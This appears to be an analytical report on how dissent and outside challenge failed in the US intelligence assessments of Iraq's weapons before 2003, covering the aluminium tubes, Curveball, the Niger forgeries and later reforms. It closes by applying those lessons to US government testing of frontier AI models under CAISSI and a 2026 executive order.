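| Inside diameter | 74.4 | 74.4 | 84 | 69.85 | 74.2 |
| Outside diameter | 81 | 81 | 96 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6 | 3.175 | 1 |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | Duralumin | Duralumin | A different aluminium alloy |

The new tubes matched the rocket tubes exactly and did not match any of the rotors. Yet in July 2001 the CIA wrote that their dimensions matched a 1950s centrifuge designed by Gernot Zippe. The inside diameter was very close to Zippe's, but the walls were more than three times as thick and the tubes more than twice as long. The estimate reproduced a CIA chart that left out the rocket tubes and listed Zippe's rotor walls as up to 2.8 mm thick. Analysts had inferred that figure from an unclassified report, but Zippe told the Department of Energy that his walls were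 no thicker than 1 mm.

The CIA's analysts defended an old-fashioned design by telling the commission that Iraq would build what it could, not what was best, and that the only centrifuges it had built without much foreign help had thick aluminium rotors. But those oil centrifuges had never worked properly, and nobody had ever enriched uranium on a large scale with the Beams design they were based on. Iraq had later switched to a much better carbon-fibre design with German help, and had a full set of drawings for it. At the September meeting, the department's analysts asked which design the CIA thought Iraq would use. The CIA's centrifuge analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that one could not speculate.

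The department calculated that Iraq would have needed 12,000 to 16,000 centrifuges made from these tubes to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. Only Russia and a European consortium were known to have run more than 10,000 centrifuges of any kind. One of the department's analysts told the Senate committee's staff that his first reaction had been that "we should just give them the tubes" if Iraq really wanted to make centrifuges this way.

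The CIA's best evidence was that Iraq demanded tight tolerances, meaning it would accept only small deviations from the stated measurements. The committee agreed that the tolerances were tighter than rocket makers usually ask for. But American military rocket engineers said that inexperienced designers often specify more precision than they need, and Iraq was copying an Italian rocket, the Medusa. The tolerances were also looser than the Department of Energy expected for a centrifuge. And to make a normal thin-walled rotor, Iraq would have had to machine away most of the wall, wasting much of the precision it had paid for.

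Two of the estimate's other arguments were also weak. It described the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the project was important, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances. The claim that Saddam took a personal interest rested on one report from a liaison service, and CIA officers who attended the meeting with that service later disagreed about who had made the claim.

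### Who had the evidence

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center was the agencies' authority on conventional ground weapons. Its judgment that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets made CIA analysts more confident that they were for centrifuges. But at the time, the center did not know the tolerances of the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable American rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser's dimensions either, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. The analysts told the commission that they had not received the department's papers and had no access to the inspectors' information.

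One of the centre's analysts told the Senate committee's staff that he had learned of the department's view from the CIA and the DIA, the agencies that opposed it most strongly. The centre did not attend the September meeting, and the DIA represented it. The rocket experts and the nuclear experts therefore never debated the matter at the meeting, though each group knew facts or techniques that would have helped the other. The centre later conceded in writing that light rockets typically use 7075-T6.

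The estimate did mention, in a box explaining the centre's opinion, that inspectors had found older tubes of apparently similar dimensions in Iraq, and that Iraq said they were for the Nasser 81. The CIA's centrifuge analyst discounted this because he thought the inspectors had tested the older tubes and found that none was made of high-strength aluminium, but those tests were on other tubes. In February 2003 the US government learned that the older tubes were made of high-strength 7075-T6 aluminium.

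The CIA also failed to get the specifications of the Medusa before the war. The commission found that a CIA officer suggested obtaining them in early September 2002, and that the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. The centrifuge analyst told the Senate staff that he had twice asked the foreign government for information and received nothing about the rocket. Even if both accounts are correct, the agency lacked the most obvious comparison when it declared a rocket unlikely.

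Later that month the CIA asked a team of contractors to review the question. On 16 September it gave them a stack of its own material and the Army centre's analysis, and the next day they endorsed the CIA's view without consulting the Department of Energy. In January 2003 CIA analysts also approached the American military rocket engineers, who said the tubes were perfectly usable for rockets. One of the engineers felt that the CIA analyst "had an agenda". The engineers and the analyst disagree about whether he gave them the wall thickness, one of a rocket tube's basic measurements. He said he had withheld it because they did not have the necessary clearance.

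The dispute over spin tests was similar. The estimate reported that a tube had reached 60,000 rpm without balancing, a rough sign that it could serve as a rotor. In January 2003 the CIA announced that a balanced tube had reached 90,000 rpm, about the speed at which a Zippe machine of this diameter would run. Its report described five tests and said this tube had run for two hours. In May, after the invasion and questions from the Department of Energy, the CIA corrected the report. There had been 31 tests, and only one tube had run at 90,000 rpm without visible damage, for 65 minutes.

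The department thought even this result counted against the tubes. It wanted rotors to survive speeds about 20% above 90,000 rpm, because they would have to run constantly for years. The stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so a 20% margin in speed means a 44% margin in stress. The few tubes that the contractors spun to failure broke between 96,000 and 100,100 rpm, a margin of only about 14 to 24% in stress. The CIA had not invited the department to take part. When the Senate committee's staff asked why, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

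Restricted access contributed to the error. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes, and most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not answer them. But the Department of Energy had circulated the most important fact, the match with the Nasser 81, more than a year before the estimate. The commission considered the question largely technical and thought the agencies knew the facts or could have found them out. It blamed the error on the assumption that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the evidence mostly supports that explanation. The CIA had several chances to test its view against people who knew more about centrifuges or rockets, but it either did not take them or used them to look for support for that view.

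### Why the objections carried little weight

The estimate's key judgments included INR's objection in a box of its own. The Department of Energy's view of the tubes was easier to miss. It took up one sentence in parentheses, which began by saying that the department agreed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most of the technical argument was in an annex.

The phrase "most agencies" also made the objection seem weaker than it was, because it reflected the number of agencies on each side and not their expertise. At the September meeting, the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite images supported the CIA and the DIA on the tubes. That made four agencies against two, but neither of the additional two had expertise in centrifuges comparable to the Department of Energy's. The CIA also told senior policymakers that all the agencies agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. This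 was true, but it did little to show what Iraq wanted them for.

Many qualifications appeared only in the body of the estimate. The second sentence of the key judgments stated without qualification that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". The section on biological weapons did not repeat the statement, and a CIA analyst later told the Senate committee's staff that the sentence should have begun with "we assess". In July 2004 John McLaughlin, by then the CIA's acting director, accepted that the key judgments lacked adequate qualifications. Kerr reports that he also argued that anyone who read the whole document would find "ample material for serious debate". This is a fair defence of the full text, but key judgments are written for people who will not read the rest, and few members of Congress read the full text.

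The layering of judgments also made dissent harder because it hid where an objection would have been most useful. By the commission's account, the claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons rested on three successive inferences: that the tanker trucks were a sign of such weapons, that Iraqi forces must therefore already have them, and that Iraq must have restarted production to supply them.

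If each of the three inferences has an 80% chance of being right when the one before it is, the chance that all three are right is about 51%, so this evidence alone would make renewed production roughly as likely as not. The real figures are unknown, and the chance for the first inference may have been much lower than 80%, since such trucks could also be there to fight fires. But the estimate stated as fact that production had resumed. To write a useful footnote, an agency that doubted what the trucks meant would have had to trace the conclusion back through the earlier papers.

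Confidence about chemical weapons also rested partly on Curveball. But the estimate presented chemical and biological weapons in separate sections, so a reader could easily have taken them as independent support for the view that Iraq was rearming. Nobody wrote a strong objection to Curveball, though one would have weakened both judgments.

### What the public and the White House received

When Senator Richard Durbin asked for the estimate on 9 September 2002, he also asked for an unclassified summary for the public. The CIA's October white paper, which played down the agencies' doubts and disagreements, looked like that summary, but Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of it dates from July, before Congress had asked for an estimate. Some of the white paper's certainty may therefore have come from a text the CIA wrote before the agencies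 met to argue, and not only from removing the dissents from the estimate.

Newspaper readers could learn that the tubes were in dispute, but not necessarily who was on which side. On 13 September the *New York Times* quoted an administration official as saying that the best technical experts, at laboratories such as Oak Ridge, supported the CIA. Oak Ridge belongs to the Department of Energy. Officials there, including the head of its intelligence unit, told the Senate committee's staff that the vast majority of the department's scientists and nuclear experts disagreed with the CIA.

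Some secret papers also left out the dissents. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a long declaration about its weapons. A CIA review, *U.S. Analysis of Iraq's Declaration*, said Iraq had failed to explain the tubes or its attempts to buy uranium from Niger. The review did not mention that INR and the Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes, or that INR doubted the uranium story. It apparently reached the President before either could comment on the draft. When an INR analyst complained, a CIA analyst answered that all agencies had been invited to take part. The INR analyst replied that he and his Department of Energy colleagues had read the declaration at the CIA, but had left before anyone there wrote the talking points and had not known about them. A second version on 30 December, for use with the National Security Council, also omitted the dissents. A Department of Energy analyst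 warned in an e-mail that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over the tubes and Niger.

But the commission found that the CIA continued to tell senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, while suggesting that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story. This made it look as if Iraq had fooled the dissenters. It also made the CIA's view nearly impossible to disprove, because analysts could count Iraq's denials as further evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges.

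### Doubters inside the CIA

Only agencies can add footnotes to an estimate. INR and the Department of Energy could print their objections because they did not answer to the CIA's managers, but a CIA analyst who disagreed with his agency had to persuade those managers first.

WINPAC forced out the two analysts who called for reassessments in late 2003. George Tenet received a briefing on the evidence against Curveball on 4 February 2004, but analysts told the commission that even then managers did not want to "go down the road" of admitting it. The CIA was even slower on the tubes. By March 2005 its analysts agreed that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but the agency had not published a reassessment.

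Their removal cannot have affected the estimate, which was a year old by then. But it suggests what a CIA analyst might have risked by objecting earlier, when there was no failed search to support him. The lack of recorded dissent within the CIA before the war is therefore weak evidence that its analysts all agreed.

### Too narrow, or too easy to miss?

One view is that the dissents were too narrow to matter. Even if INR, the Department of Energy and the Air Force had won every argument, the estimate would still have included the high-confidence judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. None of the three disputed that Saddam was dangerous or that he wanted nuclear weapons. An administration that had decided on war could have used that estimate almost as easily.

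But the rest of the estimate would have been very different had INR prevailed. It would have contained no claim of a revived nuclear programme and no forecast of a bomb by 2007 to 2009. The commission wrote that many people would regard the nuclear judgment as the most important one the agencies made. Iraq had already had chemical weapons in the 1980s, whereas the prospect of a nuclear weapon within a few years gave some reason to act soon. Without the nuclear judgment, a senator who was undecided about the war might reasonably have voted differently.

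The dissents were buried in the white paper and the December review, but less so in the estimate itself. A member of Congress who read only the key judgments would have seen INR's objection, but could not easily have seen how strong the dissenting case about the tubes was, or that the government's nuclear experts had made it. The Department of Energy is partly to blame, because it weakened its own argument by accepting that Iraq's nuclear programme was under way.

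Neither view explains the lack of dissent on biological weapons, where secrecy probably mattered more. INR was willing to dissent alone on the nuclear programme, and its biological analyst told the Senate committee's staff that without Curveball's reports, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for mobile plants and was trying to buy suitable parts. The warnings that the CIA kept to itself could therefore have given INR grounds for a footnote on biological weapons too.

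## Would challengers from outside have caught the error?

Outside challengers, in the strict sense, are people who did not help to make a judgment and do not answer to those who did. INR and the Department of Energy objected to the estimate, but they were not outside challengers because they had helped to write it. In 2002 and early 2003, some outside challengers, such as UN inspectors and independent experts, had no general access to American secrets. Others, such as members of Congress, were cleared challengers, who could see the secret evidence. The challengers without clearances caught more of the error, though not all of it.

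### The Niger papers

The story that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger came from a foreign intelligence service, which gave the CIA three reports in late 2001 and early 2002. According to *Case Study*, one included the purported "verbatim text" of a July 2000 agreement to sell 500 tons. Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract and would have known if there had been one. But he also described a June 1999 meeting with Iraqis who wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium.

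By October 2002 some CIA officials doubted the story. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes how they persuaded the White House to drop it from Bush's speech in Cincinnati on 7 October. The officials wrote that the evidence was weak, that one of the two mines was flooded and the other was under French control, and that Iraq already had a large stock of uranium oxide.

Two days after the speech, Elisabetta Burba, a journalist at the Italian magazine *Panorama*, brought copies of papers about the supposed deal to the US embassy in Rome. Her source wanted 15,000 euros in return for their publication, and she wanted the embassy to tell her whether the papers were genuine. Copies then reached several offices.

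| Reader | Received the papers | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| INR | 15 October 2002 | Its Iraq nuclear analyst suspected them at once |
| A division of the CIA's operations directorate | 16 October 2002 | Someone filed them in a vault and did not pass them on |
| WINPAC | 16 January 2003 | Its analysts noticed some inconsistencies, and the CIA sent the papers to the State Department for translation |
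| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | February 2003 | It found that they were forgeries and announced this on 7 March |

INR's analyst remarked in an e-mail on the "funky" embassy stamp. Another paper in the bundle described a military campaign against the major powers that Iraq and Iran would join and Niger's embassy in Rome would direct. The analyst found this plan "completely implausible", and the paper's stamp matched the one on the uranium agreement. He had not yet noticed anything wrong with the names or dates.

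The CIA's analysts did not ask for copies because they thought they already had the text, and because the uranium story was not important to their case. On 13 January the INR analyst told colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax, and a CIA analyst realised that WINPAC had never obtained the papers. On 17 January, the day after the papers arrived, WINPAC cited Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in a paper for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had asked for evidence of a nuclear programme other than the tubes. One analyst told the committee's staff that he would not have counted the story among the CIA's best evidence, but had lowered his standard because there was so little else. Other WINPAC analysts thought the story would help their case if true, since magnets and machine tools have innocent uses but Iraq had no such use for uranium. On 28 January Bush repeated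 the claim in his State of the Union address and attributed it to the British government.

Officials also neglected other leads. In November a Navy report gave the telephone numbers of a West African businessman who was supposedly coordinating the deal, and claimed that the uranium was in a warehouse in Benin. The Defense HUMINT Service examined the warehouse in December and saw what looked like bales of cotton, but it did not publish its findings until 10 February. Nobody called the businessman, and the CIA's operations directorate told the committee that "no one even thought to do that".

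The IAEA had asked for information on 6 January. The US government handed over the papers in February and, according to the CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), told the IAEA it had concerns about their veracity. The IAEA found forged signatures, misspelled words, wrong titles for officials and a reference to an outdated law. One paper dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Voice of America's *ElBaradei Dismisses Allegations Iraq Tried to Import Uranium from Niger* (2003) reported that the IAEA also checked the papers against correspondence from Niger's government. The CIA accepted the finding within days and recalled its three reports in early April. In June it told George Tenet that it no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad.

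Anyone with a calendar could have caught the wrong weekday, and no one needed American secrets to detect the other faults. If the liaison service's "verbatim text" was complete, the CIA might have noticed some of these faults early in 2002. Burba, who had no clearance, went to Niger, came to doubt the story and did not publish it.

But INR's analyst had a clearance and was suspicious of the papers from the start, so a clearance did not prevent someone from seeing through them. The IAEA could do more about the problem than he could. His doubts circulated among colleagues for three months before WINPAC asked for copies, whereas the CIA recalled its reports within about a month of the IAEA's public statement. The IAEA also had no need for the story to be true, while WINPAC's analysts were looking for evidence to add to the tubes.

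The forgery was an easy test in some ways. The papers were crude, and by October 2002 a journalist had supplied them, not a spy whom the CIA had to protect. Their exposure came only two weeks before the invasion. It did little damage to the estimate, which had left African uranium out of its key judgments.

### Inspectors and centrifuge experts

The IAEA was right about the aluminium tubes too. It agreed with the Department of Energy that they could be used in centrifuges but were poorly suited to it. After its inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, it concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. On 7 March 2003, as Hans Blix recounts in *Disarming Iraq*, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. By then, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections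 in Iraq*, the agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites.

Blix led the other UN inspectors, who covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. On 8 February, three days after Colin Powell's speech, some of them searched Djerf al-Nadaf, the site where Curveball claimed to have worked. They found nothing to support his story, according to the 2005 Los Angeles Times investigation. The Arms Control Association notes that before the war the inspectors had found no stockpiles or revived programmes anywhere in Iraq, but they could not account for some of its old chemical and biological weapons.

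The more likely these searches were to find a real programme, the more an analyst should have changed his mind when they found nothing. Suppose he was 90% sure in November 2002 that Iraq had one, or odds of 9 to 1, and thought the inspectors had an even chance of finding it by March. When they found nothing, he should have halved the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If he thought they had a 90% chance, the odds should have fallen to 0.9 to 1, or 47%. Trucks are easy to move and hide, so an even chance may be about right for mobile germ factories. A plant with thousands of centrifuges would be much harder to conceal, so an analyst who believed in one should have come close to changing his mind, but the agencies barely adjusted either judgment.

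Experts outside government had less information, but some rightly doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. David Albright, a physicist who had worked with the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq and ran a small research institute in Washington, publicly questioned the claim in September 2002 and reported that government scientists were divided over it. He could assess it without a clearance because the question was largely about engineering and early centrifuge designs were public. He could not check the claims about germs and nerve gas in the same way, and after the invasion he told a reporter that he had accepted what the administration said about them.

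### Outsiders who believed it too

Most outsiders were in Albright's position on chemical and biological weapons. Like the main foreign intelligence services, most of them believed Iraq had some. An article on the Chilcot inquiry in the online magazine War on the Rocks describes Britain's assessment as not very different from the American one. Allies were somewhat more careful about the tubes. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee noted that it had no definitive intelligence linking them to a nuclear programme, and Australia's assessment agency kept changing its view.

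France opposed the war, so its agreement seemed especially valuable. In November 2002 a French foreign ministry official told American diplomats that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, although Niger had not shipped any. In March 2003 the US government learned that the French had relied on the same forged papers.

The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2004 that any community that works in secret is vulnerable to groupthink. That is plausible, but people who worked in the open also believed that Iraq had weapons. The outsiders who did better had their own evidence or expertise, such as the inspectors' visits to Iraqi factories or Albright's knowledge of centrifuges. An outside panel that read only the agencies' files in September 2002 would probably have asked for more caution, but would have been much less likely to conclude that Iraq had no weapons.

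### What Congress read

Members of Congress could have read far more of the American evidence than Albright could. All members, and aides with clearances, had access to the full 92-page estimate before the Senate voted to authorise war on 11 October 2002. The best source on how many senators read it is a 2007 survey by The Hill, *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, for which reporters contacted current and former senators who had taken part in the vote. Twenty-two said they had read the full estimate, and the offices of 38 said that the senator had not or could not recall. Six declined to comment and 30 did not reply.

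Other figures are lower than 22. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that only six senators had read the estimate, citing logs that readers had to sign. The Intelligence Committee later said that no record existed of who had read it, while a former senior congressional intelligence aide told The Hill that the number was certainly under ten. By 2007 it was embarrassing to admit having voted without reading the estimate, so 22 is probably too high.

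The many senators who skipped the full report relied on summaries and on briefings from Powell, Tenet and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who were making the case for war. John Kerry, who voted for the war, said he had not needed to read it because he "got it from them straight".

Those who did read the estimate came to different conclusions. Patrick Leahy said its findings were enough to make him vote against the war, while Pat Roberts said he thought Saddam had the weapons because of them. The estimate left out the doubts about Curveball, so neither senator could have learned of them from it.

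A senator who noticed a problem also could not say much about it in public. Richard Durbin, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, said in 2007 that the secret information he had seen did not match what the administration was telling the public, but that his duty of secrecy had kept him from saying so. ElBaradei was under no such restriction when he announced that the Niger papers were forgeries.

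### Red teams

Since Congress and the public cannot examine every secret judgment, the Robb-Silberman commission wanted the agencies to employ their own critics. In *Case Study* it called for a formal system of competitive and even "explicitly contrarian" analysis by groups "licensed to be troublesome". An innocent explanation, such as that the tubes were for rockets, may get no serious attention unless someone is assigned to work it out.

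But the commission also called such groups "at best, an incomplete solution". A red team usually tests a finished judgment, after the analysts have decided which reports to believe. The commission therefore wanted analysts to consider other explanations for each piece of evidence as it came in.

In a later chapter, the WMD Commission warned against making one permanent office responsible for dissent. It thought colleagues would stop taking the office seriously, good analysts would not want to work there, and the office would develop its own biases. It preferred to assign red teams case by case, and it also proposed at least one research institute that the agencies would fund but largely not control. The institute could afford experts who would not work for government rates, and if there were several institutes, competition among them would make them harder for the agencies to co-opt.

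William Colby, who ran the CIA in the mid-1970s, proposed a formal devil's advocate after the agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. According to the CIA's history of the episode, *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, the proposal never led to a decision, but it helped inspire the Red Cell, a small CIA office for unconventional analysis that Tenet set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission thought the Red Cell had been especially valuable on Libya. Although the office already existed, the agencies wrote the Iraq estimate without a red team.

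The best-known experiment with cleared outsiders is a warning. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let a group of outside experts called Team B read the secret evidence on Soviet strategic aims and draw their own conclusions. They were mostly hard-liners who thought the CIA too relaxed, and they described a far more threatening Soviet Union. In *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* (Los Angeles Times, 2004), the former Pentagon official Lawrence Korb argued that the exercise came from an unwillingness to accept the professionals' unbiased judgments. The commission wanted more contrarian groups, but it also thought Team B was flawed because it took only a harder line.

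Something similar happened before the Iraq war. Staff under Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's links to terrorists and presented their findings to the White House. They had clearances and did not answer to the CIA. A former State Department official told the Arms Control Association that their conclusions were more alarmist than the agencies'. The Senate committee later judged the agencies' analysis of Iraq and al-Qaeda accurate, so in this case cleared challengers disputed a judgment that was broadly right.

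### The 2004 act and Directive 203

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. It created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies, a job the head of the CIA had previously done while also running the CIA. The director must assign a person or office to ensure that the agencies carry out alternative analysis, which the act also calls red-team analysis. Someone must also review finished papers for objectivity and sound method and report to Congress every year. The director must also name an official to hear complaints about bias or political pressure from analysts in the director's own office.

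The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director's office issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. It requires analysts to be objective, timely and independent of political considerations, and to use all available sources. It also sets standards for presenting an argument, several of which seem to describe what was missing in 2002.

| Standard in Directive 203 | What it would have required in the Iraq estimate |
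|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | A statement that no American had questioned Curveball and that nobody had validated him |
| Explain uncertainty | A reason for high confidence in weapons about which the agencies had little specific information |
| Separate evidence from assumptions | An admission that the figure of up to 500 tons came mainly from gaps in Iraq's old accounts and from its production capacity |
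| Consider alternatives | A serious account of how Iraq might have destroyed its weapons and still obstructed inspectors |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | An explanation of why "could have" biological weapons had become "has" |

The 2015 version also gives probability ranges for terms analysts use. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. An analyst who had to choose one of these terms for the claim that Iraq had chemical weapons would at least have had to decide how sure he was.

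These rules concern how analysts reason and write. Neither the act nor the directive gives outsiders a right to test the evidence or protects the director from the President. The Carnegie Endowment had proposed a fixed term for the head of intelligence, perhaps six years, during which a President could remove him for illegal acts or gross neglect but not for failing to advance the administration's agenda. Congress did not adopt the proposal, and the President can dismiss the director at any time.

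### Iran and bin Laden

The strongest evidence for the reforms is the November 2007 estimate on Iran. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Two years earlier, they had been highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. The published summary defined the confidence levels, and a footnote excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment from the term "nuclear weapons program". Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate as chairman of the National Intelligence Council, had been a senior official at INR in 2002.

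In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003 and had done only scattered work afterwards. This broadly supports the 2007 estimate. Critics complained that the estimate's headline drew attention away from enrichment, the hardest part of making a bomb, but they were objecting more to its emphasis than to its accuracy.

The agencies had reversed an established judgment, though the White House did not welcome the change. The new rules may not have been the reason. The agencies had fresh intelligence about Iran's decision, and the Iraq analysts had nothing comparable. After the embarrassment over Iraq, analysts would probably have taken more care even without a directive.

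In 2011 the CIA believed it had found Osama bin Laden in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, arranged for a red team of analysts who had not worked on the case to review the evidence. According to published accounts, the most sceptical of them put the chance that bin Laden was there at about 40%, while a leading CIA analyst on the case was 95% sure. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at 60% and told President Barack Obama that the circumstantial evidence for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than the evidence for bin Laden's presence. Obama put the chance at about 50% and ordered the raid.

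Obama learned how much his advisers disagreed, whereas Bush had not learned of the disagreement about Curveball. But bin Laden was in the compound, so the red team had no error to correct. The people who were surest turned out to be right, but one case cannot show whether they were also better judges. Suppose one group puts the chance of a yes at 95% and another at 60% on each of ten separate questions like this one. If 95% is accurate, the answer will be yes to at least nine of them about 91% of the time. If 60% is accurate, that will happen only about 5% of the time. Ten cases would therefore help a good deal in deciding whom to believe, but agencies seldom get ten comparable cases with known answers.

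### The Venezuela assessment and after

In 2025 President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan immigrants, claiming that Venezuela's government was working with the gang Tren de Aragua. The National Intelligence Council found no such coordination. Weeks later, in May, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard removed the council's acting chairman, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) reports that her office described the removals as part of an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

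Each of them had more than 25 years of experience. Gabbard's office told reporters that they had opposed Trump but gave no examples, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025) reports that officials there also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had been "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda. The officials said they would bring the council into the director's office to prevent politicisation. The New York Times reported that Gabbard's chief of staff had earlier asked for the assessment to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the President.

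If the complaints were sound, Gabbard may have had good reason to act, but outsiders cannot judge complaints they have not seen. Other analysts could see that two senior officials had lost their posts soon after the council published an unwelcome finding. The council was able to reach that finding with the 2004 reforms in place, but the reforms did not protect its leaders afterwards.

The upheaval continued in 2026. Brian O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, argued in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* that Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director suggested a more political role for the office. Later in June, Pulte removed roughly 50 career and political staff within days, according to David DiMolfetta (2026) in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*. In July, Julia Curlee (2026) argued in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and withdrawn clearances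 were teaching intelligence officers to keep quiet. A clearance is a weakness for a challenger in this respect, because the government can end an official critic's access, whereas Albright had none to lose.

Congress may also have less evidence. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported in November that intelligence sharing on Iran and other threats, both with Congress and within the government, had slowed during Trump's second term and at times stopped. Their sources were eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. If they are right, legislators who want to challenge a secret judgment may not receive the evidence in time.

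### What would show that cleared challengers are enough

Some evidence has to stay secret, so only people with clearances can examine it. Proposals for outside assessors of secret AI model tests face the same difficulty. Whether cleared challengers can replace uncleared ones is partly an empirical question, and a government could collect evidence on it.

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of the challengers' objections that agencies could later compare with the facts. It would have to include the mistaken objections as well as the correct ones, because a group that objects to everything will sometimes be right. It should also show what happened after each objection. INR's doubts about the Niger papers were correct, but for three months they made no difference to what the CIA told policymakers.

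A government could also give one group the secret file on a question, ask another group to answer from public sources alone, and score both once the answer was known. On the tubes, people without clearances would probably have done about as well as people with them. They would have done much worse on Curveball before the war, since hardly anyone outside the intelligence services knew he existed. If the cleared group regularly matched or beat the other, and officials acted on its findings, that would be good evidence that cleared reviewers could do the job without outsiders.

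The challengers would need some independence for their findings to mean much. The officials whose work they review should not be able to choose or dismiss them, and some challengers should have kept their posts after an unpopular finding. They would also need to gather evidence beyond the file. A cleared panel that saw only what WINPAC had written about Curveball in 2002 would have read that he was credible. It would have had to ask for the liaison service's doubts, or for a meeting with Curveball, to learn anything else.

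## How the United States now tests AI models in secret

Two parts of the US government now test frontier AI models. A small civilian office in the Commerce Department has done so since the Biden administration and has published some of its results. In June 2026 President Trump added a classified process, in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models to cover. The government has finished but not published the rules for participating companies, and officials reportedly told the civilian office to stop releasing reports.

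### The civilian testers

The civilian office began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

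Companies voluntarily let the centre test their models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which the centre announced on 5 May 2026. The centre can test models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just what it refuses to do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

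By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's public list of the centre's news and reports mentions only a handful. So most of what the government had learned from these tests was probably unpublished even before Trump's order.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the White House published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Within 60 days, the NSA, the Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, roughly how well they can hack. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

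The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The wording leaves some doubt about how much the director decides. The sentence assigning "such a determination" to the director follows one about setting the threshold. A later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets the designation, without naming an official. Most readers have assumed that the director both sets the threshold and decides whether a particular model meets it.

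The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, who could then do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

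Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. News reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. An earlier draft had a 90-day review, but Trump rejected it because he worried that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

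The classified process is narrower than a general safety review. It would not cover a model just because the model could help someone make a pathogen or deceived its users. CAISSI still has a role in some of these areas. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the task of leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, including biological and chemical ones.

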